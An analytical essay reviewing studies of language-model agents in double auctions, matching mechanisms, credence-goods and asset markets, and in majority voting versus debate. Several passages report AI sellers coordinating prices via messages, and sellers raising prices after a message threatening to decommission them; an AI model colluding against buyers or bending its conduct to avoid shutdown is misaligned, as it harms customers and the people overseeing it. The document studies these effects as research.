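Gode and Sunder's constrained random traders averaged 98.7% efficiency in a double auction, while GPT-5.4 never averaged more than 67%. Taken at face value, this means that capable agents can score below an institution's floor, and that an evaluator could improve the market by replacing a frontier model with a simple random bidding rule. The random traders succeed because they make large concessions without trying to profit, and the auction turns these concessions into trades.

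But the two figures come from different markets. The 1993 traders had different values and costs, traded under a time limit, and many had several units. In Smith's market, each agent has one unit and ten of the 22 agents are extra-marginal. These conditions lowered random traders' efficiency in Gode and Sunder's later work. Struski and colleagues did not run random traders, so the efficiency such traders would reach in their market is unknown.

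Small differences in the rules can change that floor a lot. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* modifies the 1993 model so that traders can't redraw their offers, and finds that the ban on losses is then no longer enough for an efficient allocation. Learning sharply raises efficiency in this version, although it slightly lowers efficiency when traders can redraw. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reports a replication showing that the 1993 results depend crucially on a detail of the market's protocol that others had overlooked.

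Even so, random traders would probably avoid GPT-5.4's particular problem. Suppose random sellers can ask for up to $4. If the buyer with a value of $3.25 and the seller with a cost of $0.75 each make one offer, the offers cross 30% of the time. In Struski and colleagues' market, an agent can also try again whenever the software picks it, and its best offer stands in the meantime. Constrained random traders are therefore unlikely to do as badly as GPT-5.4, though they might well do worse than GPT-5.4 mini.

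Unconstrained random traders would do far worse than either. Smith's buyers and sellers have the same 11 numbers on their cards. If traders accepted any price, they would all eventually trade, and the total gain would be $22 − $22 = $0, an efficiency of 0%.

The choice between these two floors therefore matters more here than it did in 1993. The right floor is 0% if avoiding losses counts as the agents' skill, and in that case even GPT-5.4 contributed a great deal to the score. If the instruction in the prompt counts as a market rule, the constrained floor is the right one and GPT-5.4 may well have reduced the score.

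The missing test is therefore to run both kinds of random trader with the same values and costs, the same rule for improving quotes and the same 300 turns. Struski and colleagues have published their code, and random traders need no calls to a model, so the test would cost almost nothing. If constrained traders scored 95%, all three models would be losing gains that random trading achieves under the same rules. If they scored 60%, GPT-5.4 mini would be adding more than 20 points and GPT-5.4 would be doing slightly worse than random. The test should also record prices. Cliff and Bruten found that random traders need symmetrical supply and demand to trade near the equilibrium price. This market has that symmetry, so the random traders' average price should be close to $2.00, whereas GPT-5.4 mini averaged between $2.13 and $2.33.

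The floor would be quite different in Chupilkin's double auction, which had four buyers and four sellers. Each agent got only one turn per round, in which it could accept an offer, post one or pass, so long one-cent contests were impossible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 realised 81.4% of the possible gains, close to GPT-5 mini, but Gemini 2.5 Flash realised only 35.2%. A random trader would often waste its single turn, so even 35.2% isn't obviously below the floor.

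### Two studies with simple baselines

*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) compares a language model with random bidders. Households with solar panels sell electricity to their neighbours in a simulated double auction with ten buyers and ten sellers. A buyer who fails to trade pays the power company 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a seller who fails to trade gets 10 cents from it, so each trade between neighbours gains the pair a combined 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, whoever they are. Everyone submits one price per round, and the market matches the highest bids with the lowest asks.

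The random bidders pick any price between 10 and 20 cents. If each household trades the same amount, the number of trades equals the number of bids among the ten highest of the 20 prices. Bids and asks come from the same range, so that number is five on average, and the random bidders' expected efficiency, the floor for the models, is 50%. Markets of GPT-5 mini agents traded more than markets of random bidders throughout the 100 rounds. Knowing which prices others will accept helps an agent a lot when it can make only one offer per round, but random traders with 300 turns can find such prices by trial and error.

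Lotfi and colleagues also tested a simple learning program, which usually repeats whichever price has earned it the most and occasionally tries another. It matched the language model after about 40 rounds. They then put all three kinds of bidder in one market and raised both of the power company's prices by 7 cents. This change in the environment was enough to make the learning program do worse than the random bidders, because it kept offering prices that had worked before, while the random bidders drew from the new range. The language model's results hardly changed.

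*BLAST* (Abognah and Basir, 2026) uses a baseline with more knowledge built in. It compares agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash with programs that follow fixed formulas. One seller and three buyers trade 25 rights to use radio frequencies, under three ways of selling. In a direct sale, the seller posts a price. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so it makes sense to bid less than the rights are worth. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so it is best to bid the full value.

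| Buyers' values | Way of selling | Gemini agents | Fixed formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Direct sale | 53.4% ($2,775) | 57.1% ($2,800) |
| Different | First-price | 48.1% ($2,600) | 56.6% ($2,775) |
| Different | Second-price | 64.9% ($3,050) | 55.4% ($2,550) |
| The same | Direct sale | 75.0% ($4,050) | 75.0% ($3,975) |
| The same | First-price | 75.0% ($3,525) | 75.0% ($3,975) |
| The same | Second-price | 71.0% ($4,050) | 75.0% ($4,275) |

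The language model was more efficient in one of six cases, tied in two and less efficient in three. Abognah and Basir conclude that their agents outperform the formulas in key metrics, which is a generous reading of this table. The percentages are also hard to compare because the benchmark changes from case to case, which is why some equal percentages correspond to different dollar gains. The results seem to come from a single simulation per case.

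The formulas are a stronger baseline than random bidding because they contain the standard advice from auction theory, such as bidding two-thirds of the value in a first-price auction with three buyers. The Gemini agents' scaffold contained much of the same advice, including an instruction to bid close to the true value in second-price auctions. The comparison therefore measures how much a language model adds when its designers have already worked out the strategy, and in this case it added very little.

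### High prices and collusion

Failure to reach equilibrium also affects research on whether AI sellers collude. Researchers often treat prices above the competitive level as a sign of collusion, which assumes that sellers acting independently would reach that level. GPT-5.4 mini's prices were above it in every round, although the agents could not message each other. This was probably because its buyers were less patient than its sellers. Nearly 40% of the buyers' bid increases exceeded 25 cents, while over 90% of the sellers' price cuts were one cent.

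Lotfi and colleagues saw an even larger drift. In their markets of language models, the price rose from about 14 cents per kilowatt-hour to 18 over the 100 rounds and was still rising at the end. Sellers could see that buyers kept accepting higher prices, which were still below the 20 cents the power company charged. The buyers' gain fell from 6 cents per kilowatt-hour to 2. The sellers did not communicate with each other, but an observer who saw only the prices might suspect a cartel.

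Struski and colleagues direct this criticism at a group of studies that includes *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), but it applies to that study only in part. Agrawal and colleagues define collusion as coordination together with high prices, and look for each separately. In the main experiment, five sellers and five buyers, all running on GPT-4.1, trade a metal over 30 rounds. The metal costs every seller $80 and is worth $100 to every buyer. The sellers can message one another in ten sessions and can't in another ten. A second model reads each seller's private reasoning, but not the messages, and rates it from 1 to 4 for signs of coordination.

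Sellers who could exchange messages showed more coordination in their reasoning and asked for higher prices that were closer to one another's. In one session, a seller suggested to the others that they "hold firm on higher asks for now". Sellers without messages did not keep their prices above the benchmark after the first ten rounds. The two conditions differed only in whether sellers could exchange messages, so the comparison doesn't depend on assuming that independent models reach equilibrium. It is decent evidence that the messages led sellers to coordinate.

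The evidence that coordination raised the prices buyers paid is weaker. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Agrawal and colleagues use $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between $80 and $100. But at any price between those two, five buyers want to buy and five sellers want to sell, so supply and demand alone can't show that a price such as $92 is too high.

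The messages did not raise the sellers' profits either. Total profit averaged $451 with messages and $613 without, though these intervals overlap too. Dividing these totals by the average profit per trade suggests very roughly 43 trades with messages and 80 without, out of a possible 150. If so, the main harm was to efficiency, because the sellers held out for prices that buyers often refused.

Prices rose most when a message from the company's chief executive threatened to decommission sellers that failed to keep healthy profit margins. The average trade price was then $96.26, well above the range of the other sessions with messages. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that each seller may have become more reluctant to lower its price without colluding. Replacing a seller's rivals with random traders would help to distinguish this reluctance from collusion, because a seller that still held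 out for $96 would not be relying on the others to do the same.

### Asset markets

In some markets, language models come much closer to the theoretical price than people do. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, used an experiment known for producing *bubbles*, in which people push an asset's price far above its value and the price then crashes. Traders start with four shares and 100 units of cash. In each of 30 periods, a share pays either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. At the end, the experimenter buys back every share for 14. The average payment of 0.7 equals the interest on 14 in cash, so a share is worth 14 throughout.

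The researchers ran 19 markets with people and three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each market. They measured the mean squared difference between the price and 14. This section also gives the square root, which is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the price.

| Traders | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.7 |
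| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.10 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 5.69 | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 17.33 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.37 | 5.1 |
| People (average price) | 429.80 | 20.7 |

All six models did far better than people, although Grok-2 produced a small bubble and crash, and GPT-3.5's prices kept climbing. When Henning and colleagues had different models trade with each other, prices stayed close to 14 in two markets, and one market had a bubble.

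The contrast with Smith's auction is probably due to what the traders can calculate. Anyone who reads the instructions for the asset market can find the right price by dividing 0.7 by 0.05, and a language model is likely to do so and then trust the answer. Agents in Smith's auction can't calculate the right price of $2.00, because each knows only its own value or cost. They have to discover it by trading, and one-cent steps make that harder.

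Not all models behave well in asset markets. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 models and found a wide range of behaviour, with some acting more like people than like the textbook trader. Markets with a mix of models could swing widely without any outside shock. Agents that raised their own profits sometimes made prices more volatile, so a single agent's profit is a poor guide to how well a market of such agents will work.

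## Different market rules for the same models

Most of the trading experiments so far kept the auction and changed the traders, but an experiment can also keep the models and change the rules. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) proposes this as a general method for safety tests. The tester fixes the agents, their objectives and the state of the task, varies one rule, and attributes any change in collective behaviour to that rule. Using this method on seven populations of models in 33,924 games, Chen found that changing the rule for allocating consequences altered how safe the groups were.

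When the same models trade under a different market rule, any change in the results may come partly from the rule itself and partly from how the agents respond to it, as with human traders. The rule's direct effect should carry over to other models, and even to agents that trade at random, but the agents' response may not.

### Matching job seekers with companies

Some markets, such as those that match pupils with schools or trainee doctors with hospitals, have no prices and rely partly on the participants' preferences. Economists have designed *matching mechanisms* for these markets, which are fixed procedures that turn rankings into pairs. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compares five of these mechanisms with free negotiation in ordinary language.

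An example with three job seekers and three companies shows what such a mechanism is supposed to achieve. Each company has one job.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Y | X | Z |
| Ben | X | Y | Z |
| Cleo | X | Y | Z |
| Company X | Ana | Cleo | Ben |
| Company Y | Ben | Ana | Cleo |
| Company Z | Ben | Ana | Cleo |

In *deferred acceptance*, each company provisionally keeps its best applicant so far. Ana applies to Y, while Ben and Cleo apply to X, which keeps Cleo. Ben then applies to Y, which prefers Ben to Ana. Ana then applies to X, which drops Cleo. Y prefers Ben to Cleo, so Cleo ends up at Z. The final pairs are Ana–X, Ben–Y and Cleo–Z.

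This matching is *stable* because nobody would rather have no partner, and no job seeker and company would both prefer each other to their current partners. But it isn't *Pareto efficient* for the job seekers, because Ana and Ben could swap jobs and both get their first choice without making Cleo worse off. The swap would make the matching unstable, because X would then employ Ben, and X and Cleo would prefer each other to their partners. None of the six possible matchings is both stable and efficient.

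A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if no job seeker can gain by submitting a false ranking. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof, but the Boston mechanism is not, because every acceptance is final. Under the Boston mechanism, if everyone is honest, Cleo gets X and Ana gets Y in the first round, which leaves Ben with Z. If Ben falsely ranks Y first, Y takes him instead of Ana.

The table gives the outcome of each mechanism when all three job seekers are honest, and whether theory guarantees each property in general.

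| Mechanism | Main rule | Outcome | Stable | Efficient | Strategy-proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Companies can replace an applicant they have accepted | Ana–X, Ben–Y, Cleo–Z | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | The same, but without provisional places that keep others out and come to nothing | Ana–Y, Ben–X, Cleo–Z | No | Yes | No |
| Boston | Every acceptance is final | Ana–Y, Ben–Z, Cleo–X | No | Yes | No |
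| Random serial dictatorship | Job seekers choose in random order | Depends on the order | No | Yes | Yes |
| Top trading cycles | Job seekers can trade their priority at companies | Ana–Y, Ben–X, Cleo–Z | No | Yes | Yes |

Ben lost job X because Cleo held it briefly, so efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance removes X from Cleo's list and starts again. In top trading cycles, Ana has top priority at X and Ben at Y. Each wants the job where the other has priority, so they trade.

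Hoshino and colleagues used five job seekers and five companies, five sets of preferences, and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran 100 trials in every combination. All agents knew everyone's preferences, which made it as easy as possible to see when lying would help. In the negotiated markets, job seekers and companies exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds. In the markets with a mechanism, each job seeker submitted one ranking and the software determined the matches.

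The results matched much of the theory. Deferred acceptance gave stable matchings in at least 86% of trials in every setting, while negotiation between randomly paired agents did so in at most 60%. Random serial dictatorship was efficient in at least 99% of trials, compared with at most 46% for the same kind of negotiation. Negotiation worked better when job seekers could choose whom to contact, producing stable results in 99% or 100% of trials in three settings but in less than 70% in most others.

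The models were also more honest than people under three of the mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Honest rankings, people | Honest rankings, models |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | about 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | about 70% | 87% |
| Random serial dictatorship | 40–60% | 99–100% |

People were less honest under deferred acceptance than under its efficiency-adjusted version, although lying can help only under the second. The models were more honest under deferred acceptance (95%) than under the efficiency-adjusted version (87%), as the incentives would suggest. However, the example prompt that Hoshino and colleagues print for deferred acceptance repeats the description of the efficiency-adjusted version word for word. This is probably an editing mistake, but if the agents received that prompt, different instructions can't explain the gap.

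Top trading cycles worked less well than theory predicts. It would have been efficient in every trial if the rankings had been honest, but in some settings it was efficient in fewer than half. Gemini was honest about 70% to 90% of the time under this mechanism, less often than under the efficiency-adjusted one, even though the latter isn't strategy-proof. People were honest between 56% and 96% of the time in two earlier experiments with top trading cycles, so Gemini had no clear advantage over them. The wording of the prompt also affected efficiency, which averaged 60% across all the markets when the prompt described companies and job seekers, and 67% when it described schools or nurseries with identical preferences.

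Two trivial programs help separate the mechanism's effect from the agents' ability. If every agent were a program that submits its true preferences, deferred acceptance would always produce a stable matching and top trading cycles would always produce an efficient one. A clever agent can do no better under these mechanisms, and it may do worse. A program that submits random rankings would do very badly. In one of the five sets of preferences, every job seeker had a different first choice, so only one of the 120 possible matchings was efficient. Random rankings under deferred acceptance or random serial dictatorship would produce that matching less than 1% of the time.

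A random ranking in a matching market carries no information, whereas even a random bid in a double auction carries some, as long as it can't exceed the trader's value. Matching mechanisms and honest agents are therefore complements, even though ranking honestly takes no intelligence.

Some of the advantage over negotiation may also come from removing half of the decision-makers, since the mechanisms used the companies' true priorities automatically, while the negotiated markets needed five more agents to act on them. The models' honesty may depend on having read about matching theory, because they sometimes named a mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning without prompting. They might not respond the same way to a new mechanism with the same properties.

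### Reviews, payments and scores in a code market

*House Rules*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, varies the rules of a small economy. Its agents play in a poker tournament that rates their skill, trade code in a marketplace and talk in a public chat. The researchers ran this economy 39 times, plus some matched controls, and changed how the tournament scored players, whether the marketplace had public reviews, who paid for purchases, and whether agents could see each other's model family.

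Agents made 12.2 purchases in three hours when the market had public reviews and buyers paid sellers. Without reviews, they made 2.5 under the same cooperative prompt. When the researchers restored reviews and credited sellers without charging buyers, purchases rose to 32.0.

These large effects must have come almost entirely through the models' decisions, because a buyer that decided by coin toss would have bought the same amount under all three sets of rules unless it ran out of money. A model that ignored reviews might not react to their removal. The price ceilings that Gode and Sunder tested, by contrast, lowered prices even when traders ignored them.

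The number of purchases is also a poor measure of how well the market worked. Agents who pay nothing have little reason to avoid useless code, so 32 free purchases could be worth less than 12 paid ones. Calculating efficiency would require knowing how much each piece of code helped its buyer.

The tournament result uses a different kind of random baseline. In poker, *laddering* means trying to outlast other players for a higher finish, for example by avoiding risky hands while others go out. Under a score based on finishing place, which rewards laddering, 19 of 291 agent-runs (each one agent's record in one run) showed extreme laddering.

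The researchers shuffled the outcomes among the players within each game and counted again to find how many agent-runs would be "extreme" by chance. If "extreme" meant finishing in the top half of eight games in a row, for example, and places were random, the probability would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%, and 291 agent-runs would produce about one case. With the study's actual criterion, shuffling gave about 0.76 cases, so the observed number was 25 times as high.

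Shuffling keeps every game's results and removes only the link between each result and the agent who achieved it. This creates random agents from existing data and makes luck an unlikely explanation for the 19 cases. It doesn't rule out skill, since a strong player will also survive unusually often under any scoring rule. To attribute the cases to the scoring rule, an evaluator needs the same count from tournaments that score players differently, such as by chips won.

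Some of the other findings are harder to generalise. The effect of a rule that equalised ratings depended on which agents were in the population. Showing agents' model families led to one request for agents of the same model to coordinate, but nobody answered it, so this result is very little evidence about collusion.

### Sellers who know more than buyers

A patient often can't tell which treatment they need, or whether the doctor provided the one they were billed for. Economists call such services *credence goods*. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates a market for them with four sellers and four customers, all running on GPT-5.1.

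Each customer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solution is worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stays out of the market gets 1.6. Sellers can cheat by undertreating a big problem, overtreating a small one, or charging for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one.

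Erlei and Meub compared a market without rules to one with *verifiability* and one with *liability*. Under verifiability, customers can see which treatment they received, so sellers must charge the listed price for it. Under liability, sellers must solve the problem but can still overtreat and overcharge. The costs determine how much an average treatment adds to the combined income of seller and customer, regardless of price.

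| How the seller chooses a treatment | No rule, or verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| The cheapest one allowed | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| At random from those allowed | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| The one the customer needs | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Liability works directly, doubling the gain from a seller who only wants to save money and adding nothing if the seller is honest, so it substitutes for honesty. Verifiability restricts only prices, so it can help only if the agents react to it. If a seller charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, both earn a profit of 1, so the seller gains nothing by cheating. In theory, customers should notice this and choose that seller.

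The agents did not reason this way. Erlei and Meub first ran single-round markets, giving sellers one of three objectives or none. Without rules, customers almost never took part unless the prompt told sellers to maximise the combined payoff of seller and customer. These sellers set prices so low that they lost money. Under verifiability, customers of sellers without an objective also took part, but they received the wrong treatment. Under liability, every customer took part, whatever the sellers' objective.

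The next experiment had 16 rounds, left out liability, and compared the models with people who had played nearly the same game in an earlier study. The figures are for markets where customers could not recognise sellers from one round to the next. Efficiency is the achieved share of the possible improvement over a market where everyone stays away.

| Sellers | Efficiency, no rule | Efficiency, verifiability | Undertreatment, no rule | Undertreatment, verifiability |
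|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 34% | 73% | 53% |
| Model, no objective | 47% | 9% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Model, own profit | 50% | 20% | 100% | 97% |
| Model, fairness | 89% | 75% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Model, combined payoff | 87% | 95% | 6.4% | 3.3% |

The sellers' instructions affected undertreatment more than the market rules did. Telling sellers to care about fairness instead of their own profit lowered undertreatment from nearly 100% to under 2%. Verifiability changed the models' undertreatment by about three points at most, compared with 20 points for people. Letting customers recognise sellers lowered undertreatment only slightly, to 87% among sellers without an objective in the market without rules.

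The efficiency figures need more care. Total income per round in the market without rules was 14.3 for people and 14.6 for models with no objective, which is almost the same. The percentages differ because human sellers also received 1.6 when they had no customers. If everyone stayed away, people would have earned 12.8 in total and the models 6.4:

people: (14.3 − 12.8) ÷ (24 − 12.8) = 13%

models: (14.6 − 6.4) ÷ (24 − 6.4) = 47%

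It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from these two percentages that the models' market worked much better than the human one.

Verifiability may not have caused the fall in efficiency from 47% to 9% either. In the market without rules, customers who took part paid 4.66 on average and were left with 1.61, so sellers must have solved about 63% of their problems. With verifiability, customers paid 2.70 and kept 1.32, which implies 40%. Sellers in both markets almost always used the cheap treatment, which solves only small problems. Customers in the first market must therefore have had many more small problems, although the design made small and large problems equally likely. If each market had had equal shares of the two, efficiency would have been about 25% without rules and 31% with verifiability. Erlei and Meub conclude that verifiability often makes markets of models worse, but the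 evidence suggests that it had very little effect with these sellers.

In the market without rules, owners would earn less by telling their sellers to be fair. Fair sellers roughly broke even, while sellers maximising their own profit earned 1.31 per round. Verifiability reversed this order, with fair sellers earning 0.85 and profit-maximising ones 0.54. So the rule may matter after all, because it could give a company a reason to tell its sellers to be fair.

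Changing the market's rules can have more effect than changing the models' instructions. In *Institutional AI* (2026), two firms run by language models decide how much to produce. Prices fall as total supply rises, so both can profit by producing less. Adding written prohibitions to the prompt brought no reliable improvement, while a governance system that sent the firms notices during the game reduced the incidence of collusion from 50% to 5.6%. The prompt still set each firm the goal of maximising its long-run profit, which conflicted with the prohibitions. Erlei and Meub replaced the goal, which may be why their instructions had such a large effect.

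### Other models and random traders

Testing one model can't show whether its response to a market rule is typical. Chupilkin ran four models under five market rules, including the double auction, with the same four buyers and four sellers each time. A *call market* collects all the offers before matching them. In posted-offer markets, sellers set prices and buyers choose among them, while in posted-bid markets, buyers set prices and sellers choose among them. In bilateral bargaining, the software pairs buyers and sellers at random, and each names one price. The figures are percentages of the possible gains from trade.

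| Model | Call market | Posted offers | Posted bids | Double auction | Bilateral bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92.3 | 68.2 | 68.0 | 80.4 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5 | 98.2 | 74.8 | 85.8 | 89.1 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8 | 54.8 | 51.1 | 81.4 | 33.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 68.2 | 59.8 | 35.2 | 81.0 |

On average, the models realised 88.6% of the gains in the call market and 56.4% in bilateral bargaining. Chupilkin attributes such differences to the rules, which is correct for these models, but only about half of the 32-point gap is a direct effect of the rules. Traders who all named their true values and costs would realise 100% of the gains in the call market and an average of 84% in bargaining, because random pairing sometimes puts together people who can't trade profitably. The direct effect on such traders is therefore 16 points. The other half of the models'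 gap depends on how they set their prices.

In the bargaining market, Chupilkin's software corrected any offer that would have meant a loss, so the right comparison is with random traders under the same constraint. If random sellers asked for up to 100, the highest value of any buyer, they would realise about 18% of the gains. Sonnet realised 33.2%, which is 15 points above that floor, and Gemini realised 81.0%, close to the 84% that the pairing rule allows.

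The best market rule depends on the model. Sonnet did best in the double auction, which was the worst of the five markets for Gemini. A designer who had tested only Sonnet would probably choose the double auction.

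## Majority voting and debate among models

When several models answer the same question, they need an institution that combines their answers into one. The simplest is a majority vote. In a debate, the models also read and respond to each other's answers. Most debates still end with a vote, so their scores mix the effects of two institutions, discussion and voting.

### How a debate works

The standard procedure, as *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes it, has four steps:

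1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. Each agent reads the other agents' answers and reasoning.
3. Each agent answers again, either keeping its answer or changing it. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds.
4. The software counts the final answers, and the most common one wins.

Suppose the right answer to a sum is 12, and five agents first answer 12, 12, 15, 15 and 15. An immediate vote would give 15. If one of the agents that answered 15 then reads the others' working and corrects its own mistake, the final vote gives 12 because of the discussion. But if the first answers were 12, 12, 12, 15 and 15, a vote would have been right without any discussion.

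An evaluator can separate the effect of voting from the effect of debate by taking the majority answer twice, once from the agents' first answers and once from their last. The effect of voting is the first majority's score minus the average agent's score on the first answers. The effect of debate is the last majority's score minus the first majority's score. The debate's records already include the first answers, so the evaluator can do this without running the agents again.

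### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose five agents answer a question with two options. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 83.7%

The *Condorcet jury theorem*, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, shows that majority voting among independent voters improves accuracy if each voter is right more than half the time and reduces it if each is right less than half the time. If each agent is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 90.1% of the time with nine agents and 95.0% with fifteen. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among five is right 31.7% of the time, which is worse than one agent alone.

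Agents that guess at random between two options score 50% with or without a vote, so voting has a much lower floor than the double auction. Voting can only magnify the agents' existing tendency to be right or wrong. In the two-by-two formula, the interaction between voting and the agents is +13.7 points for agents that are right 70% of the time and −8.3 points for agents that are right 40% of the time.

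Voting helps weak agents more when questions have many possible answers, because the most common answer can win without a majority. Suppose each agent is right 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of six wrong answers with equal probability. A vote among five such agents is right 59.6% of the time if the software breaks ties at random, because their errors rarely coincide.

If five agents are each right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right 70% of the time. If they share only some of their mistakes, voting can improve accuracy, but only up to a limit. Suppose every agent gets the same fifth of the questions wrong and is independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest, which still gives each agent 70% overall. A majority vote of five agents is then right 78.7% of the time, and adding more agents could not raise that above 80%.

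### How often models make the same mistake

Agents running on different models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often this happens using data from two public leaderboards. On the first, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

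In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how overlapping errors affect a vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

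To express this as a number of votes, Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics, in which n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With nine voters and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more voters with the same correlation could not raise it above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable minority views, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, sometimes almost evenly. But disputed items probably don't explain the whole result, since the panel also had only about two effective votes in a task that asked which of two responses was better.

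Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims, then

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, 4% of false claims would get past both models. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, 9.8% would. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce that share to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 but using models that each accept only 15% of false claims would reduce the share to 6.8%. In this example, the improvement in accuracy helps more than the reduction in correlation.

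Gorbett and colleagues reported the two correlations in their study of 15 open models. They judged what each model accepted by applying simple classifiers to its internal activations. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered shared acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

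*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations between agents' errors don't determine how a larger group will do. Three agents that are each wrong half the time are enough to show this. In every row of the table, any two agents' errors are uncorrelated.

| How the three agents err | All three wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12.5% | 50% |
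| Always none or two of them at once | 0% | 25% |
| Always one or three of them at once | 25% | 75% |

Chen therefore measured how often every model in a pool is wrong. Across 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. No method that picks one of the models' answers, including a vote on their first answers, could score above 94.8% on these problems. A few of the 17 may have faulty answer keys, but the ceiling is striking for such a large and varied pool. A debate might exceed it if the agents work out an answer that none of them gave at the start.

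A majority vote can also fail when one of the models has the right answer. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) found that, in debates between three different models on six benchmarks, the minority was right in about a quarter of the cases where the models disagreed. Always choosing the right side would have added about 10 points. The study trained a small classifier on the debate records to decide when to overturn the majority, and 81.2% of its reversals were correct. A language model given the same job recovered more right answers but lowered accuracy overall.

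### Scoring voting and debate separately

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) scored voting and debate separately on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense and judging which of two responses people would prefer. Five copies of one small model either voted on their first answers or debated for two, three or five rounds. In some debates each agent read all the others' answers, in others each read only some of them, and in others a central agent combined them. The table shows average accuracy.

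| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote among five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best of the nine forms of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |

With Llama, voting alone raised the score 10.4 points above a single agent's, and adding debate cut that gain by 2.5 points, to 7.9. An evaluator who compared debate only with the single agent would report the 7.9-point gain and probably credit the discussion. Debate did worse than voting even though the comparison favours it, since it uses the best of nine forms of debate and a two-round debate produces 15 answers while the vote uses five.

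For Qwen, however, the whole gap between voting and debate comes from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate setup with the highest average score got 76%. Over the other six benchmarks, that setup averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. Debate therefore seems to have added nothing to most of Qwen's results and badly damaged its arithmetic. With Llama, the vote beat the best debate setup on six of the seven benchmarks.

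Choi and colleagues found similar results with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. On school mathematics it scored 75.7% alone, 94.3% with a vote and at most 94.0% with debate. Debate had one of its better results when the smaller Qwen agents were given different roles, such as doctor or psychologist. It scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for a vote.

### Why talking might add nothing

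To explain these results, Choi and colleagues modelled an agent's belief as something like an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. After reading the other agents' answers, it adds one ball of the matching colour for each answer, including its own.

Suppose each of five agents starts with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers in a round are right, and an agent that sees this split ends up with nine of its 15 balls for the right answer, which is still 60%. If all five answers are right, its belief in the right answer rises to 11/15, or 73%, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 6/15, or 40%. Averaged over all possible rounds, its belief stays at 60%.

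In general, let S be the number of balls in the urn, p the share that are right, n the number of answers the agent reads and c the number of those that are right. Then

new belief = (pS + c) ÷ (S + n)

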